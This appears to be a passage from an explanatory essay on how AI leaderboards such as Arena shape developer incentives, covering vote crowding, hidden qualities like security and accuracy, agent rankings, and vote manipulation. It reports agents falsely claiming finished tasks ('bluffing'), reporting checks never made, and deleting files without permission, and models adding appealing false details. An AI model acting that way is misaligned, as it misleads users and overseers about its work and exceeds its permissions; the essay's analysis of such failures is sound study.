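Crowding occurs on benchmarks as well as in votes. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks and found that in 12 of them, several models shared the leading tier because the test had too few questions to separate them. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 models shared that tier.

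Crowding makes pleasing voters more tempting, since even a few points can change a model's rank. But Raman and colleagues also studied which models people use, and their figures suggest that the top place may matter less than it used to. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, the effective number of developers in use grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. (The effective number counts developers in a way that gives little weight to those with a tiny share of use.)

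Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused any of these trends. Developers also read the same research and hire one another's staff, and a company's weakest skill may simply be the easiest to improve. All eight categories are based on votes, so "coding" here means winning votes on coding questions. The data can't show whether developers are catching up in anything voters don't notice.

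### A skill that voters can't see

The model itself can suggest what happens to such a skill. As an illustration, which is not in the paper, suppose that identical developers can invest in appearance and security. An investment of x in either produces an ability of ln(1 + x), so each further unit helps less, and each unit costs 0.05. Between equal competitors, a small gain in ability raises the chance of winning by a quarter of that gain. Investing a little more in skill k therefore pays

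w_k × 0.25/(1 + x_k)

per unit. Developers stop when this falls to 0.05, which gives x_k = 5w_k − 1, or zero if that number is negative.

| Weight of appearance | Weight of security | Investment in appearance | Investment in security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 3 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 2 | 1 |

If voters can't see security, its weight is zero and the contest gives developers no reason to invest in it, however little investment it needs. In this example, even a weight of 20% is too low, because the first unit of investment would only break even. That threshold depends on the invented numbers, but the result for zero weight does not.

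A zero weight predicts that developers will neglect the hidden skill, but the skill gets worse only if work on the visible one damages it. This may have happened when El and Zou's models learned to add appealing but false details. Work on the visible skill can also improve the hidden one. In the full model, one investment can raise several abilities, and better reasoning plausibly helps with both layouts and back ends. Developers also have other reasons to invest in security, such as customers who test for it.

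A ranking based on votes can also fail to reflect preferences that many voters express. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, in which 60% of users rank them from a to f and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The Bradley–Terry ranking follows the majority, so its top three are the three models the minority likes least. If the minority wanted short, cautious answers, a developer aiming for the top three would have little reason to provide them. The paper proposes a ranking in which any large group of users has at least one model it likes near the top.

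### Arena's new measures

In Raman and colleagues' model, whoever runs the evaluation chooses the weights. Arena could therefore encourage developers to improve a hidden quality by measuring it, and it began doing so in 2026.

In July, Arena added a version of its text and search rankings in which factual accuracy counts for 25% and votes count for the rest. Software extracts the checkable claims from both answers in a contest, and AI search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful answer and beats a false one, so a model loses no points in this part of the score for admitting ignorance, much as Kalai and colleagues recommended. The votes are meant to keep models from gaining by never saying anything useful.

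In ordinary chats, answers contained about five claims on average and 87% of claims were true, so there were roughly two false claims in every three answers. Accuracy and votes had a weak positive correlation across models, and Arena calls them "largely orthogonal". This is roughly what we would expect if voters gave accuracy very little weight. It is also evidence against the stronger claim that the models voters like best are the least accurate, which would produce a negative correlation.

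Most of the top models lost points when accuracy counted, but the leaders on any measure will usually fall when a weakly related one is mixed in. The trends over time are more informative. Voters have favored newer models from nearly every company, but only OpenAI's have also become steadily more accurate. Google's and Anthropic's have stayed about as accurate as they were a year ago.

The accuracy adjustment was off by default at launch, so a developer that wanted a high place in the main ranking could ignore it.

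Arena's ranking of agents, which carry out longer tasks, does without pairwise votes. Arena assigns models to sessions at random and measures how much better or worse the outcomes are with each one. Arena started with five signals:

| Signal | What Arena looks for | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user marks the task as a success | User |
| Praise or complaint | Praise outnumbers complaints | User |
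| Steerability | The user accepts a requested correction | User |
| Bash recovery | The agent recovers quickly from a failed command | Computer |
| Tool hallucination | The agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

"Hallucination" here doesn't cover false statements. It may also have become a less important signal. Arena revised its signals in November, and its *Coding Index* (2026) lists task completion, praise, steerability and reliable use of commands, but not tool hallucination.

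This is a better test than a quick vote, because people who work with an agent for an hour will notice more of its failures. But three of the original signals still depend on the user's reaction. Arena observed that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who is fooled may well click the button that confirms success.

In October, Arena introduced a separate ranking that addresses this problem, the Alignment Index, based on 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models. It covers actions the user didn't ask for, statements attributed to the wrong source and false claims of having finished a task. Some agents had deleted files without permission or reported checks they never made. The index is the closest Arena has come to rewarding a hidden quality directly, but it adds to the pressure on developers only if they care about their rank on it as well as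 on the better-known leaderboard.

### Training for the test and manipulating votes

Developers can also train for a new measure. According to Fleisig and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2026) model a contest in which developers invest in post-training aimed at particular benchmarks, and analyze a remedy called "tune-before-test". Every model gets similar training for a test before it is scored, so developers gain less from having trained for that test in advance. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the copy that had not been trained on Arena data would get the same training as the others before the comparison.

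The remedy suits benchmarks with fixed tasks and models that outsiders can train. Companies with private models would have to cooperate. On Arena, it would also mean training every model to please voters, which might make the ranking fairer but no better at measuring hidden qualities.

People can also change a ranking without changing a model, because anyone can vote and voters write their own prompts. Fleisig and colleagues simulated several kinds of manipulation on a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. If a manipulator could add votes equal to about a tenth of the dataset, a single method could raise a model by up to 15 or 20 places, and a combination by up to 45. Arena now reports 82 million votes, so adding the same share would be much harder. The simulations show that such rankings are vulnerable, but they aren't evidence that any company has cheated.

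### What business customers notice

Businesses that pay for working software give developers a reason to care about qualities that a crowd overlooks. An Arena visitor can vote and leave, but a restaurant that uses a model to build its booking page will notice within days if no bookings arrive, and it can take its money elsewhere. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, says that businesses are no longer satisfied with standardized test scores and want to know which model suits their own needs.

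Anthropic is the best example of an AI company that grew quickly without chasing viral hits. Its revenue passed OpenAI's in 2026, although it sells no image or video generator. OpenAI had both until it closed Sora. Anthropic's models are also strong at tasks that businesses pay for, and on November 22 they held the top three places on Arena's coding index.

It is harder to show that Anthropic grew because its models have better hidden qualities. Price and volume could explain much of its revenue. Coding agents use far more computing than chats do, and Anthropic's are expensive. On the coding index, a typical task cost $33 with Claude Fable 5.2 and about $2 with Gemini 4 Carbon. A company that charges this much can have more revenue, though not necessarily more profit, than a competitor with a much larger audience, particularly if most of that audience uses a free product.

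Accuracy and alignment, which users can't easily check, don't explain Anthropic's success either. In its July analysis, Arena found that voters generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models were more accurate. According to IT之家, several OpenAI models were near the top of the first Alignment Index, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Anthropic's models were popular with voters and good at coding, but they were behind OpenAI's on at least these two measures.

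Customers and voters may not disagree much. Raman and colleagues found that models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the text OpenRouter processed. That is a wide band, since a model 150 points behind would lose about 70% of its contests with the leader. OpenRouter also handles only part of the market. Even so, the people paying for models mostly choose ones that voters also rate highly. Customers and voters may be responding to the same qualities, or some customers may be using the leaderboard to choose.

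Paying customers also can't punish failures they don't discover. A crash or a missing order is obvious, but security flaws like those Deng and colleagues found can go unnoticed until someone exploits them. Large companies can hire specialists to look for them, but a small shop that had a model build its website probably won't.
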